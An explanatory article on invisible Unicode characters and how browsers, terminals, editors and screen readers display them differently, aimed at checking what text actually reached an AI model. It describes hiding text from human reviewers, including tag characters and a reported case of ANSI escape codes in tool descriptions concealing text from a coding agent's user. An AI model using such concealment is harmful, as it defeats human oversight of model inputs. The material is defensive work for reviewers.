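# When people, screen readers, logs and AI models see different text: recording what an AI system was given

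## Bytes, characters, glyphs and tokens, and why some characters are invisible

A large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, receives all its input as data, including the user's question, the developer's instructions, and the emails and web pages that other software fetches for it. The people who oversee such a system may read the same text on a screen, hear it from a screen reader, feel it in braille, or find it months later in a log. Each of these forms is a view of the text, and the views can differ. Some characters are in the data but invisible on a screen, and a document's layout can hide passages or show them in a different order. To find out what text reached a model, a person first has to know which view they have, and that requires understanding how computers store text.

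In phishing emails from early 2026, Microsoft found the word "funding" with an extra character after "fun", which the senders had inserted so that spam filters would fail to recognise the word. The character, U+E0020 (named TAG SPACE in Unicode), carries no message and is invisible, so the reader sees an ordinary seven-letter word.

A computer holds text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and a byte by itself is not a letter. Two conventions stand in between. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text, assigns each character a number, its code point; people write it as U+ and a hexadecimal number (base 16, with A to F as the digits after 9). An encoding then turns code points into bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding for files and web pages, spends one to four bytes on each code point. UTF-16, which Windows and JavaScript use internally, works in units of 16 bits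 and spends one or two of them. Here is the phishing word in each form:

| | f | u | n | TAG SPACE | d | i | n | g | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On screen | f | u | n | nothing | d | i | n | g | 7 letters |
| Code points | U+0066 | U+0075 | U+006E | U+E0020 | U+0064 | U+0069 | U+006E | U+0067 | 8 |
| UTF-16 units | 0066 | 0075 | 006E | DB40 DC20 | 0064 | 0069 | 006E | 0067 | 9 |
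| UTF-8 bytes | 66 | 75 | 6E | F3 A0 80 A0 | 64 | 69 | 6E | 67 | 11 |

For the plain word, all four counts are 7. A mismatch between the counts is therefore the easiest sign of a hidden character to check for, though accented letters and emoji also cause mismatches. Programming languages also measure length differently. For the string with the hidden character, Python counts code points and returns 8, while JavaScript counts UTF-16 units and returns 9.

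The four bytes of TAG SPACE follow the pattern 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, prescribes this pattern for every code point from U+10000 upwards. A decoder uses the opening bits of each byte to determine where a character starts and how long it is, and the 21 places marked x hold the code point.

1. Write E0020 in binary, four bits to each hexadecimal digit: 1110 0000 0000 0010 0000.
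2. Add a zero on the left to make 21 bits, and cut them into groups of 3, 6, 6 and 6: 011, 100000, 000000, 100000.
3. Put each group behind its prefix: 11110011, 10100000, 10000000, 10100000.
4. Turn each byte back into hexadecimal: F3, A0, 80, A0.

UTF-16 calculates its two units differently. An encoder subtracts 10000 from E0020 (both hexadecimal), leaving the 20-bit value D0020. It then adds the upper ten bits to D800 and the lower ten to DC00, which gives DB40 and DC20. In JSON, a common format for sending and logging data, the character often appears as \udb40\udc20, so an investigator who searches such a file for "E0020" will find nothing.

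The same bytes can also appear as different text, depending on which encoding the software assumes. A 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, linked to a file in which tag characters spelled out the blog's name between two square brackets. Some readers saw only the brackets, because their software correctly read the file as UTF-8 and kept the tag characters invisible. Others saw a row of accented letters and odd symbols, because their software mistook the UTF-8 bytes for an older Windows encoding, in which F3 A0 80 A0 is "ó", a no-break space, "€" and another no-break space.

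A glyph is the shape that a font draws. Glyphs do not match code points one for one. Many fonts draw "f" and "i" together as a single shape, and an accented letter may be one code point or two. TAG SPACE normally gets no glyph. Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each often a piece of a word or a few bytes. The model computes on the tokens' numbers, never on glyphs, so unless something removes TAG SPACE first, the altered word may reach the model as "fun", something unfamiliar, and "ding".

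### The four layers of a model input

People use "the input" to mean several different things, and the differences matter in an investigation. Suppose the phishing message arrives at a company whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail.

The source bytes are the message as it arrived, including headers and formatting. Mail formats often encode unusual bytes as plain ASCII characters, so TAG SPACE may appear in the message as =F3=A0=80=A0. Software then pulls out the part that the assistant should read, which is the extracted text. Some extraction software drops invisible characters and some keeps them. The application combines the extracted text with its own instructions and the earlier conversation and sends everything to the model service. The request body is the complete bytes of that transmission. At the model service, a tokenizer turns the text into the token sequence, the list of numbers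 that the model processes.

TAG SPACE can disappear between any two of these layers, so the model may not have received it even if it is in the source bytes, and may have received it even if it is missing from a cleaned-up copy of the extracted text. An exact input is a model input kept byte for byte, before any clean-up or display. A record of one is reliable only if its label states which layer was saved.

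### Which characters are invisible, and what they are for

An invisible character is a code point that is present in the data but normally doesn't appear on screen. None of the common ones is intended for deception. The table follows the descriptions in *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard.

| Character or group | Code points | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
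| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Marks where a word may break at the end of a line; a hyphen normally appears only if it does |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks possible word and line breaks in scripts without visible spaces, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Keeps neighbouring letters from joining, as Persian spelling sometimes requires |
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Asks for a joined form of neighbouring letters; also builds combined emoji |
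| Word joiner | U+2060 (formerly U+FEFF) | Forbids a line break; U+FEFF now mostly marks the byte order or encoding at the start of a file |
| Direction controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Put mixed left-to-right and right-to-left text, such as English with Arabic or Hebrew, in the right order |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choose a form of the preceding character, for instance a colour emoji instead of a plain symbol |
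| Tags block | U+E0000–U+E007F | Once labelled the language of a text; now spells region codes inside some flag emoji |

Direction controls are invisible, but they can move whole stretches of visible text within a line, so that a reader sees every letter in a different order from the one stored.

The Tags block mirrors ASCII, the old set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. U+E0020, for example, is E0000 plus 20, the code for an ordinary space. The block's designers wanted to mark the language of plain text with characters that no program could confuse with the text itself. The scheme proved complicated and unnecessary, and the Unicode Consortium deprecated the characters in version 5.1 of the standard. It restored most of them in version 8.0 and gave them their present use in emoji in version 9.0. According to the same chapter, they "can express only tag values and never textual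 content itself". Software written to the standard follows this rule, but a language model may well recover the letters that the tags mirror.

### Default ignorable: the rule behind the blank

When a screen shows nothing for TAG SPACE, the software is usually working correctly. The Unicode Consortium recommends this behaviour, and its reasoning starts from the problem of what a program should draw for a code point it does not support.

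A system without a font for an ordinary letter, such as the Devanagari letter KA, should draw a box or some other stand-in, because skipping the letter would make the reader think the text has no character there. A zero-width joiner, however, is normally invisible and only affects the characters next to it, so a box in its place would add a mark that the writer never intended. The Unicode standard therefore gives such code points a property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which means that a program that doesn't support them should draw nothing and leave no gap. The property covers almost all format characters, all variation selectors and a few others, such as the Hangul fillers used in Korean. It does not cover ordinary spaces, which have width.

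It also covers three whole ranges, including their unassigned code points, so that old software doesn't show boxes when a future version of Unicode adds an invisible control. The largest range, U+E0000 to U+E0FFF, has 4,096 code points. Tags and variation selectors occupy 337 of them, which leaves more than 3,700 that have no meaning but should still be invisible. A checker that looks only for known invisible characters will miss these.

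The word "ignorable" can mislead, because the property concerns display. It does not tell a program to delete the character, which survives copying and saving unless another rule removes it. According to *Default Ignorables* (Davis, 2008), a memo on the standard, software was for a time also meant to ignore unsupported characters of this type in general processing.

Because hidden content can be dangerous, the Unicode Consortium wants some characters to stay visible even when software cannot interpret them. Control characters and private-use characters, whose meaning depends on private agreement, should appear as a visible stand-in to avoid security problems. So should the marks that set off an annotation from the text it annotates, because without them a reader too easily misreads the line. In a comment on the Language Log post, the linguist Mark Liberman suggested that browsers would do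 better to show tag characters as gibberish. That seems too harsh on people who send flag emoji in a chat window, but he has a strong case for a screen on which somebody approves what a model will read. The standard allows for this. The consortium describes a "Show Hidden" mode in which software displays such characters on request, and its question-and-answer page *Display of Unsupported Characters* says that fonts for that mode should contain visible glyphs for them. A review tool can therefore draw TAG SPACE as a labelled box without breaking the standard.

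### Why nobody can simply ban them

The obvious remedy is to delete every invisible character on arrival. For some systems that may be acceptable, but it damages ordinary writing.

Persian uses the Arabic script, in which most letters join to the next. Writers put a zero-width non-joiner between some parts of words, such as the verbal prefix *mi-* and the verb, to keep them unjoined without a full space. Iran's national character standard calls it a "pseudo space". Without it, the letters join and the word is misspelled. In the scripts of India, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner determine which form of a consonant appears, such as a shortened half-form or the full letter with a sign that silences its vowel. Programs that search or check spelling usually ignore both characters, but the Unicode Consortium warns that "blind filtering" may erase distinctions that readers of these scripts regard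 as part of the text.

Emoji also depend on invisible characters. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2025) explains that the woman astronaut is a woman, a zero-width joiner and a rocket; without the joiner, the reader sees a woman and a rocket. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use characters from the Tags block. The Welsh flag is a black flag, U+1F3F4, followed by the tag versions of the letters g, b, w, l and s and then by U+E007F, CANCEL TAG, so six of its seven code points come from that block. Stripping the tag characters turns all three flags into the same black flag. When Microsoft first searched mail for tag characters, it used a rule that reported any code point in the block. The rule kept reporting legitimate messages, each of which contained one of the three flags.

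For tags, at least, context is enough to show whether most of them belong. In the grammar that Davis and Holbrook give, a tag sequence must begin with an emoji, end with CANCEL TAG and contain no more than 32 code points. The TAG SPACE in "funding" is invalid because it follows an "n" and has no CANCEL TAG after it. Davis and Holbrook recommend that software which supports tag sequences mark a stray tag with a "missing emoji" symbol, but software that doesn't support them will draw nothing, and a reviewer cannot tell from the screen which kind they are using. A black flag followed by meaningless tags can also satisfy the grammar, but only three such flags are recommended for general use, so a checker can store the complete list.

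No such list exists for the non-joiner. A checker can reasonably treat one as suspicious in the middle of an English word and accept one between Persian letters. However, some handwriting-style fonts also join Latin letters, so a non-joiner in an English word can be legitimate.

### What normalization changes

Developers often use normalization to clean text, but the word can mean two different operations. In its advice to mail defenders, Microsoft uses it to mean stripping or folding invisible characters before a filter looks for keywords. In Unicode, it means a family of standard transformations that give equivalent strings the same code points. These transformations do not remove the invisible character TAG SPACE.

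*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025) describes how a program normalizes text. The program first uses a table of mappings to replace each composite character with its parts. It then sorts accents and other combining marks into a fixed order. For the form called NFC, it then recombines the parts wherever a single character exists for them. "C" followed by a separate cedilla becomes the single character "Ç", and the ohm sign becomes the Greek letter omega. Correctly displayed text looks the same before and after.

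NFKC works the same way but uses a larger table that also removes differences in form. The single-character ligature "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i", a no-break space becomes a plain space, and a superscript 5 becomes an ordinary 5, so 2⁵ becomes 25. Whistler warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

None of these steps changes TAG SPACE. It has no entry in either table, the sorting step does not move it, and no rule merges it with a neighbour. The phishing word keeps the same 11 bytes after NFC or NFKC, and a search for "funding" still misses it. The zero-width characters and the soft hyphen in the table above also stay unchanged. A log that applies NFKC can therefore lose real differences in the text while keeping the invisible character.

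One standard operation, the Unicode Consortium's toNFKC_CaseFold, does remove it, along with all other default ignorable code points. The operation also removes differences between upper and lower case. It is meant for comparing strings such as user names, and it makes the altered "funding" match the plain one. It also strips the non-joiners from Persian and turns the Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag, so its output can be stored beside the original as a search key but cannot replace it.

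This matters for oversight because a person can only vouch for what they perceived. An employee who checks the phishing message before the assistant summarises it sees the seven letters of "funding" and approves them. If the extra character survives, the assistant works from tokens made from eight code points. The difference is trivial here, but the employee can't tell from the screen that it exists, and a whole sentence addressed to the model could be hidden in the same way. The employee would then have approved the message in good faith without seeing everything the model acted on.

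## Checking what a sighted reviewer sees: fonts, browsers, editors and terminals

The employee who approved the phishing message saw seven letters because the display software drew nothing for the eighth code point. Another program might have drawn a box, a blank or a question mark. A team that relies on people reading text therefore needs to know where in the drawing process a character disappears, and then test the programs its reviewers use, because those programs often display the same text differently.

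### From stored bytes to a drawn line

A program first decodes the bytes into code points. Bytes that are invalid in the assumed encoding usually become U+FFFD, the replacement character, which many fonts draw as a question mark in a diamond. The bytes for TAG SPACE are valid UTF-8, so they decode normally.

The program then works out the order of the text on the line. If a line mixes Hebrew and English, the program applies Unicode's bidirectional algorithm, and direction controls take effect at this step. It also splits the text into runs, starting a new one wherever the font, size, script or direction changes.

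If the font the page specifies lacks a character, the program searches the other fonts on the machine, a process called font fallback. Two reviewers with different fonts installed can therefore see different things in the same file.

The next step is text shaping, which turns a run of code points into positioned glyphs. HarfBuzz is an open-source shaping engine used by Firefox, Chromium (the basis of Chrome) and LibreOffice. It looks up each code point in the font's cmap table to find the number of a glyph, then applies the font's rules for the script. For example, an Arabic letter can have four forms, depending on its position in the word, and in Tamil the letter TTA followed by the vowel sign U must become a single glyph that has no code point of its own.

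TAG SPACE becomes invisible during shaping. According to HarfBuzz's *hb-buffer*, the engine by default replaces every default ignorable character with the font's glyph for an ordinary space, then sets that glyph's advance width to zero. The advance width is the distance the drawing position moves after a glyph, so the "d" of "funding" lands directly after the "n" and the reader sees no trace of TAG SPACE. The list of glyphs still has an entry for it, with an index to its place in the original text.

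The application can change this behaviour with two settings. One makes HarfBuzz keep the font's own glyph for each default ignorable character, and the other removes these characters from the glyph list. If both are on, the first takes precedence. A developer can build the "Show Hidden" mode that the Unicode Consortium describes by using the first setting with a font that has visible glyphs for these characters. HarfBuzz handles variation selectors separately. If the font has no matching variant, HarfBuzz drops the selector from the list unless the application has specified a glyph to replace it.

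Finally, the program draws the glyphs. In place of an unsupported character that should be visible, it often draws an empty box, the font's "missing glyph". Some systems instead use the Last Resort Font, whose boxes show which script the character belongs to, as the Unicode Consortium notes. When no available font has a printable character, Firefox draws a box containing the character's code in tiny hexadecimal digits, according to jfkthame (2017), a developer of its text code. Firefox's box is the best of the three for a reviewer because it shows the exact code point.

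### Which characters count as invisible in practice

The standard's list of default ignorable characters identifies characters that should be invisible when displayed. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested which characters are invisible in practice. They wanted to mark documents with characters that readers wouldn't notice, so that the documents' owner could later find out whether somebody had trained a model on them. They chose the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories as the most likely to be imperceptible, and displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text table).

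They excluded all 105 characters that had a visible effect. Some drew a glyph, such as U+0600, ARABIC NUMBER SIGN, which is officially a format character but has an ordinary visible shape. Others changed the layout, such as U+202E, RIGHT-TO-LEFT OVERRIDE, which draws nothing itself but reverses the text after it. The remaining 130 count as invisible because they didn't draw or move anything in any of the three places.

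Li and colleagues warn that "invisibility may be context-dependent", so the 130 characters may not be invisible everywhere. U+202D, LEFT-TO-RIGHT OVERRIDE, has no effect on an English sentence, which already runs from left to right, but it can reorder an Arabic one. Other characters in the set may produce a glyph or a gap in certain browsers or editors. For their main experiments, the researchers dropped the nine direction controls that remained after the first test, which left 121 characters.

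The result is a useful warning about scale but would make a poor blocklist. The two categories leave out the 256 variation selectors, which Unicode classes as combining marks, and the unassigned code points that software should also leave blank. Characters that failed the test because they reorder text are also more dangerous to a reviewer than most that passed.

Copying text out of a viewer is no substitute for inspecting the file either, because the copy can lack hidden characters that the file contains. In the same work, Li and colleagues made a PDF with all 130 characters, of which only 20 both stayed invisible and were recoverable by software. When they copied the text out of five common viewers, Evince and Gmail's viewer preserved all 20, Chrome 19, Acrobat Reader 6 and Firefox none.

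### Browsers and web tools that disagree

Many review tools are web pages, so what their users see depends on the browser. The clearest disagreement concerns control characters, the old codes for operating teleprinters and terminals, which Unicode puts in category Cc. CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, came to share the Unicode Consortium's rule that these characters should stay visible. Under the CSS rule quoted by jfkthame (2022), a browser must draw every control character except tabs and line endings as a visible glyph, and must make up a glyph if the font's own is invisible.

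Browsers have been slow to comply, partly because the rule changes how existing pages look. *Characters that should be displayed?*, a message sent to the Unicode Consortium while the CSS working group was considering the rule, pointed out that no major browser displayed these characters, so showing them would be a breaking change. But Mozilla's developers said in 2022 that test versions of Firefox had shown the characters for a long time with few problems, and that users were better served if sites fixed their broken data.

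The three main browser engines have ended up in different places:

- **Chrome.** The engine passes control characters to the font like any other character, so the result depends on the font. According to Quan (2017), they were visible by default only on Windows, where the fonts supplied missing-glyph boxes. fantasai (2022), in *Visible Control Characters Shipping Coordination*, still recorded the same dependence on fonts.
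- **Firefox.** MDN's *Experimental features in Firefox*, as it stood in November 2026, lists boxes with hexadecimal codes as on by default in Nightly, the daily test version, and off in the version that most people use. A user can turn them on with the preference `layout.css.control-characters.visible`.
- **Safari.** In the bug report Maxfield (2015), in *Control characters (Unicode category Cc) should be rendered visibly*, the engine's developers asked for the change, and Maxfield committed code for it in August and September 2021. Even so, fantasai's summary from the following year notes that a developer was unsure of the engine's situation, so a current copy of Safari needs its own test.

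A reviewer on the standard version of Firefox may thus miss a control character that a colleague on Nightly sees as a box.

Zero-width characters have also caused the opposite problem by showing up when they should be invisible. In 2017 Safari's engine still looked for a font for them, as it did for letters, and Maxfield (2017) noted in *Perform special handling for whitespace and control characters* that it might draw the missing-glyph box as a result. One user complained that U+FEFF had become visible on a wiki page in a browser built on that engine and looked terrible. Earlier that year, the engine had a fault that was worse for reviewers. It showed nothing for characters that no font on the machine could draw, including ones that the standard says should get a box. The fix in Maxfield (2017), *Unicode characters which can't be rendered in any font are invisible*, made these characters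 visible and kept default ignorable characters hidden.

Even one browser can show the same string in two ways. A Mozilla bug report describes a headline containing U+FFFC, a character that stands in for an embedded object. Firefox drew the character as a small box labelled "OBJ", because several common fonts have that glyph. Safari and Chrome on a Mac left it out of the page, but drew the box in the menu that opened when the user selected the headline and right-clicked.

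An invisible character may also affect how the letters next to it are drawn. When fantasai (2018) placed a form feed (an old page-break code) between letters, Chrome left it out of the drawing, while Firefox treated it much like a zero-width space. She asked whether such a character should stop the letters around it from joining, which the rules did not specify. A reader might notice two Arabic letters that fail to join, but in English there is usually no visible sign.

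Review software can also change what a reviewer sees. INCEpTION is a web tool for marking up text by hand. A user reported in *ZWNJ Character* (Leibovici, 2025) that it showed the zero-width non-joiner as a diamond with a question mark, although the tool's HTML editor displayed the same text correctly. Richard Eckart de Castilho, who answered for the project, explained that some browsers don't count zero-width characters, which makes the calculated positions of annotations wrong. The tool therefore replaces them with characters that have width, and the default replacement in the affected view was U+FFFD, the diamond symbol. A no-break space left a visible gap within words, and the user finally settled on a hair space, which is very thin.

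There was a good reason for this substitution, but it could mislead an investigator, because U+FFFD normally indicates bytes that a program failed to decode, and here the bytes were fine. With the hair space, the same character would look like slightly loose spacing. A reader can't tell from either view which code point is in the file.

### Terminals measure text and obey it

Developers often read logs and use AI coding assistants in a terminal, a window that displays text in a grid of equal cells. Most characters fill one cell. Chinese characters and many emoji fill two, and zero-width characters fill none (Quast, *Offering a solution for Terminal Wide Character issues*). A program that draws a table or a menu needs these widths before it prints, so it looks them up in its own list. The terminal uses a separate list. If the two lists give different widths for a character, the rest of the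 line shifts, and a program that later redraws part of that line may overwrite the wrong letters.

Terminals often disagree about how many cells a character occupies. The Unicode standard doesn't give every character a simple cell width, and terminal developers make their own choices about emoji and individual code points. Quast, who maintains wcwidth, a widely used Python library for character widths, wrote in *Perfecting Terminal Character Width Using Correction Tables* that a standard from Unicode's working group on terminals was still to come.

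Quast's testing tool, ucs-detect, measures the disagreement. *State of Terminal Emulators in 2025* describes how it prints some text, queries the terminal for the cursor's position, and compares the result with the library's prediction. In the published results, the terminal Terminology failed 1,435 of 1,445 tests with joined emoji. Windows Terminal passed all 1,445 but got the width of 31 out of 506 wide characters wrong.

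One of the joined emoji shows how such errors arise. The sequence begins with a runner (two cells), a skin tone (two), a zero-width joiner (none) and a female sign (one). When joined, the whole sequence forms one picture two cells wide, but a terminal that adds up the widths of the parts counts five cells for the first four alone.

Format characters also cause width mismatches. For U+06DD, which marks the end of a verse in the Quran, ucs-detect found that the library counted one cell but the terminal Terminator used none. The soft hyphen causes problems too, because some width functions give it a cell and some terminals draw a hyphen there. A gap or misaligned column in a terminal can therefore be the only visible sign of a hidden character, but a harmless emoji can cause the same effect.

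A more serious difference between terminals and browsers is that terminals treat some characters as commands and carry them out instead of printing them. Most of these control sequences begin with the escape character, U+001B. They can set colours, move the cursor or clear the screen, so text can change how other text looks, including text that the terminal has already printed. Quast's tool relies on a harmless control sequence that requests the cursor's position. The terminal responds by sending the coordinates back as if somebody had typed them.

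An AI coding assistant that runs in a terminal may print outside material, such as the description that tells the model what an external tool does. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reported that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, did not filter control sequences out of tool descriptions and outputs, so a malicious supplier could hide text from the user that the model still received. The security firm tested only that assistant, but noted that other command-line agents could be vulnerable, depending on how they handle these sequences. Coding agents change quickly, and a result for one early version is weak evidence about any agent in use at the end of 2026, so a team needs to test the version it runs and repeat the test after each upgrade. It can do this by putting a harmless colour code in a tool description of its own.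 If the text changes colour, the agent passes control sequences to the terminal, and any approval dialog it draws in the same window has the same weakness.

Trail of Bits recommends replacing the escape byte, 1B, with a placeholder before anything reaches the terminal. The terminal then doesn't act on sequences that begin with that byte, and the rest of each one appears as odd but readable text. This is a good minimum, but it doesn't stop a carriage return or a backspace, which move the cursor without an escape byte. Some terminals also accept single control characters between U+0080 and U+009F as the start of a command. A review tool is safer if it prints a visible label for every control character except the tab and the line feed.

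### Editors and code-review sites that give warnings

Programmers encountered the gap between displayed and stored text before AI assistants were common. *Trojan Source* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge, showed that direction controls could make source code look different to a reviewer from what the compiler, the program that translates it, would process. Most programming languages forbid stray characters in commands but allow nearly anything in comments and quoted strings. Direction controls placed there can rearrange a whole line on the screen. The compiler still reads the line in stored order, so text that looks like active code may be part of a comment, or the other way round. A language model's tokens also follow the stored order.

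The work led several projects to add warnings. GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, added a banner to files that contain bidirectional control characters, and in May 2025 it added a warning for hidden Unicode text more generally. Since late 2021, Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, has outlined invisible characters and letters that resemble other letters. The Rust developers went further and made the compiler reject bidirectional control characters in comments and strings by default.

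A banner shows only that the file contains a flagged character, and the reviewer has to find it. An outline in the editor marks the character's position, and the reviewer can hover over it to see the code point. Neither warning shows what a run of tag characters spells. Users can also turn off the editor's outlines or exempt particular characters, so two people with the same editor may get different warnings for the same file. Exemptions are useful because a file of Persian text would otherwise be full of outlines around correct non-joiners.

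A warning about hidden characters also helps only in the program that shows it. Someone might read the same change on a code-review site, in an email notification and in a terminal, and perhaps only one of the three checks for hidden characters. A missing warning should count as evidence that the text has none only after the team has seen that program warn about a known example.

### A test for each tool

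The following test string has seven invisible characters between the letters A to H. It carries no message. The two direction controls, U+2066 and U+2069, enclose a single English letter, so they don't change the order of the letters, but a tool that warns about direction controls should detect them.

1. Create the file with Python, which avoids any clean-up by an editor:

```
python3 -c 'open("test.txt","wb").write("A\u200bB\u00adC\u200cD\U000e0020E\u2066F\u2069G\u0001H".encode("utf-8"))'
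```

2. Make a hex dump, a listing of the file's bytes as hexadecimal numbers, with `xxd -g1 test.txt`. It should contain these 27 bytes:

```
41 e2 80 8b 42 c2 ad 43 e2 80 8c 44 f3 a0 80 a0
45 e2 81 a6 46 e2 81 a9 47 01 48
```

3. Open the text in every program that reviewers use: the browser-based review page, the code-review site, the editor, the mail program, the terminal. Send it by the route that real material takes, since a web form may alter it on the way. Log viewers need a fuller test, because the software that feeds them may change the text too.
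4. In a terminal, print the file; don't paste the string at the prompt, where the shell may take U+0001 for a key press. To check the width, use `printf '%s|\n%s|\n' "$(cat test.txt)" ABCDEFGH`. The two vertical bars should line up. If they don't, the terminal has given a cell to at least one of the characters.
5. Copy the displayed string into a new file, make another hex dump and compare the two. Missing bytes mean that people can't use copied text from this program as evidence.
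6. Fill in one copy of the table for each program, with its version, the operating system and the font at the top.

| Between | Character | Bytes | Usual result on screen | Seen here | Warning? | Kept when copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Zero-width space, U+200B | E2 80 8B | Nothing | | | |
| B and C | Soft hyphen, U+00AD | C2 AD | Nothing, or a hyphen at a line end; some terminals draw one | | | |
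| C and D | Zero-width non-joiner, U+200C | E2 80 8C | Nothing | | | |
| D and E | TAG SPACE, U+E0020 | F3 A0 80 A0 | Nothing, or a "missing emoji" symbol | | | |
| E and F | Left-to-right isolate, U+2066 | E2 81 A6 | Nothing; some editors and sites warn | | | |
| F and G | Pop directional isolate, U+2069 | E2 81 A9 | Nothing; some editors and sites warn | | | |
| G and H | Control character, U+0001 | 01 | A box under the CSS rule; nothing in standard Firefox | | | |

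A program that shows plain "ABCDEFGH" with no warning is probably drawing text as its makers intended, but it is unsuitable as the only view for someone who has to vouch for a model's input. That reviewer also needs the hex dump or a view that labels the hidden characters. The table should also include the date, because a font change or browser update can alter any of the answers. The table covers only sighted readers, and a colleague who works with speech or braille may get a different result from the same 27 bytes.

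## Checking what a screen reader or braille display conveys

A reviewer who is blind or has low vision may read the phishing message with a screen reader, a program that turns the contents of windows and web pages into speech or braille. The text passes through several stages, and at any of them an invisible character may disappear or become audible.

NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, is a good example because its developers discuss its faults in public and publish a detailed manual. The settings described here come from NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide*. Version 2026.2 was out by September, according to NV Access' *In-Process 8th September 2026* (2026), so a team should check the defaults in its own copy.

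### From the accessibility tree to the voice

Screen readers mostly work from an accessibility tree, a structured description of a page or window that programs expose to assistive tools. Each entry has a role, such as heading, link or button, and usually a name. A browser builds the tree from the page's code. The tree is accurate if the page's author used suitable elements and labels, as *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) explains.

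*TimeWarp* (2026), which is about AI agents that use websites, shows one wiki page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. The large title in the screenshot becomes the line "heading 'HomePage', visible" in the tree, and each link gets a line with its name. The tree leaves out the fonts and page layout. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) says more generally that visual layout can carry meaning that the accessibility structure lacks.

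NVDA presents a web page as flat text that the user moves through with the arrow keys. When the user copies a selection, NVDA by default puts its own plain-text version on the clipboard, so the copy is poor evidence of what the page contains.

Before speaking, NVDA changes the text in three steps. Cyrille Bougot, a contributor to the project, gave their order in a discussion started by Laasala (2026), in *Acute accent lost from speech output*:

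1. **Speech dictionaries** replace one string with another. In the guide's example, a rule makes NVDA say "frog" wherever the text has "bird".
2. **Symbol rules** determine which punctuation marks and symbols NVDA speaks as words, and under what names. The user chooses a general level. As a member of the NVDA users' list explains in *too silent* (2026), a user can also set an individual symbol so that NVDA speaks it only when the cursor lands on it.
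3. **Unicode normalization** applies NFKC, the transformation that removes differences in form. It is on by default for speech, so NVDA speaks a mathematical bold "𝐡" as an ordinary "h".

The text then goes to a speech synthesizer, which has pronunciation rules of its own.

Laasala noticed that "it´s", typed with a stand-alone acute accent in place of an apostrophe, reached the synthesizer as "it s". NFKC normalization caused this by turning the accent into a space followed by a combining accent. Bougot first reported that the character got through, then tested again and reproduced the loss. Somebody who knows the program well got this wrong at first, so a review team should not rely on the manual alone to predict the result.

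A dictionary rule for "funding" would not match the altered word, because TAG SPACE separates "fun" from "ding". By the guide's definition, a whole-word rule for "fun" would match the first three letters, since the next character is not a letter, digit or underscore. The symbol rules affect TAG SPACE only if they contain an entry for it, and NFKC does not change it. The synthesizer might then say "funding", "fun ding" or something else.

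For braille, NVDA passes the text to LibLouis, an open-source translator, which converts it using a table for the chosen language and braille code. Normalization is off by default for braille, so the table may have no entry for a bold "𝐡" that NVDA speaks as "h". Someone who uses speech and braille together can therefore get two different versions of the same line. NVDA can also show its speech output on the braille display, in which case the braille is no longer an independent check.

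### When speech or braille reveals more than the screen

Tim Cross, a user of Emacspeak, which adds speech to the text editor Emacs, twice heard it announce a character that a sighted reader would have missed. In *Unicode UTF-8 character* (2017), he described an electronic book in which Emacspeak read out "ZERO LL KHAH NUMBER CIRCLED TRIANGLE PI FA EQUAL EN NOON ZA". The character was a zero-width space, U+200B, and the garbled name came from Emacs's character data. In *Unicode zero width space* (2019), he reported hearing "zero width space" again and again on a web page. He wanted to filter it out, but a reviewer of model inputs would want to keep the announcement.

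NVDA has accidentally revealed differences between code points that can't be seen on screen. The letter "ô", for example, looks the same whether it is one code point or an "o" followed by a combining circumflex. ObjectInSpace (2025), in *NVDA incorrectly speaks 'normalizes' for characters with combining circumflex (ê, ô)*, complained that version 2024.4.2 read the Portuguese word "robô" as "robo normalizes". The developers had given the combining circumflex the name "normalizes" when they added mathematical symbols.

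NVDA used to read "open‐source" as "open hyphen source" if the word contained the Unicode hyphen, U+2010, instead of the usual keyboard hyphen. Its developers treated this as a fault and silenced the character inside words. That was right for ordinary reading, but it also removed a clue about the stored text. An update can therefore change what a reviewer hears even if the file and settings stay the same.

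A braille reader may feel a space that isn't on the screen. In December 2025 a user of BRLTTY, a program that drives braille displays, asked why a space now followed every Chinese character. Mielke (2025), in *Why now each Chinese character appended a space automatically on braille display?*, traced the extra spaces to the zero-width space. His code relied on Unicode classing this character as whitespace, which it doesn't, and he corrected the development version. He did not say where the zero-width spaces came from, so the extra spaces on the display do not prove that the user's text contained zero-width spaces.

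These individual reports can't establish how often such things happen, but they show that a screen reader user may notice a hidden character in text that sighted colleagues have approved.

### Characters that one program speaks and another skips

A listener can also miss text that is visible on screen. In 2021, Roselli tested a social media post with six combinations of screen reader and browser at default settings (*Reference*). The post contained words in imitation bold and italic, made from mathematical letters. NVDA 2021.2, Narrator on Windows 10 and VoiceOver on iOS 14.8 skipped those words. JAWS 2021 and VoiceOver on macOS 11.4 named each letter along with its style, and TalkBack 9.1 on Android read them as ordinary words.

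NVDA's result is out of date because NVDA now normalizes such letters by default. But NFKC does not cover every decorative alphabet. According to *Normalize decorative Unicode letters not handled by NFKC*, NVDA read white letters on black squares, such as 🅰, by their full Unicode names or not at all until its developers added a conversion. An earlier fix, *Ensure that when character normalization results in a character with symbol definition*, dealt with characters for which NVDA had announced nothing, or only "normalized".

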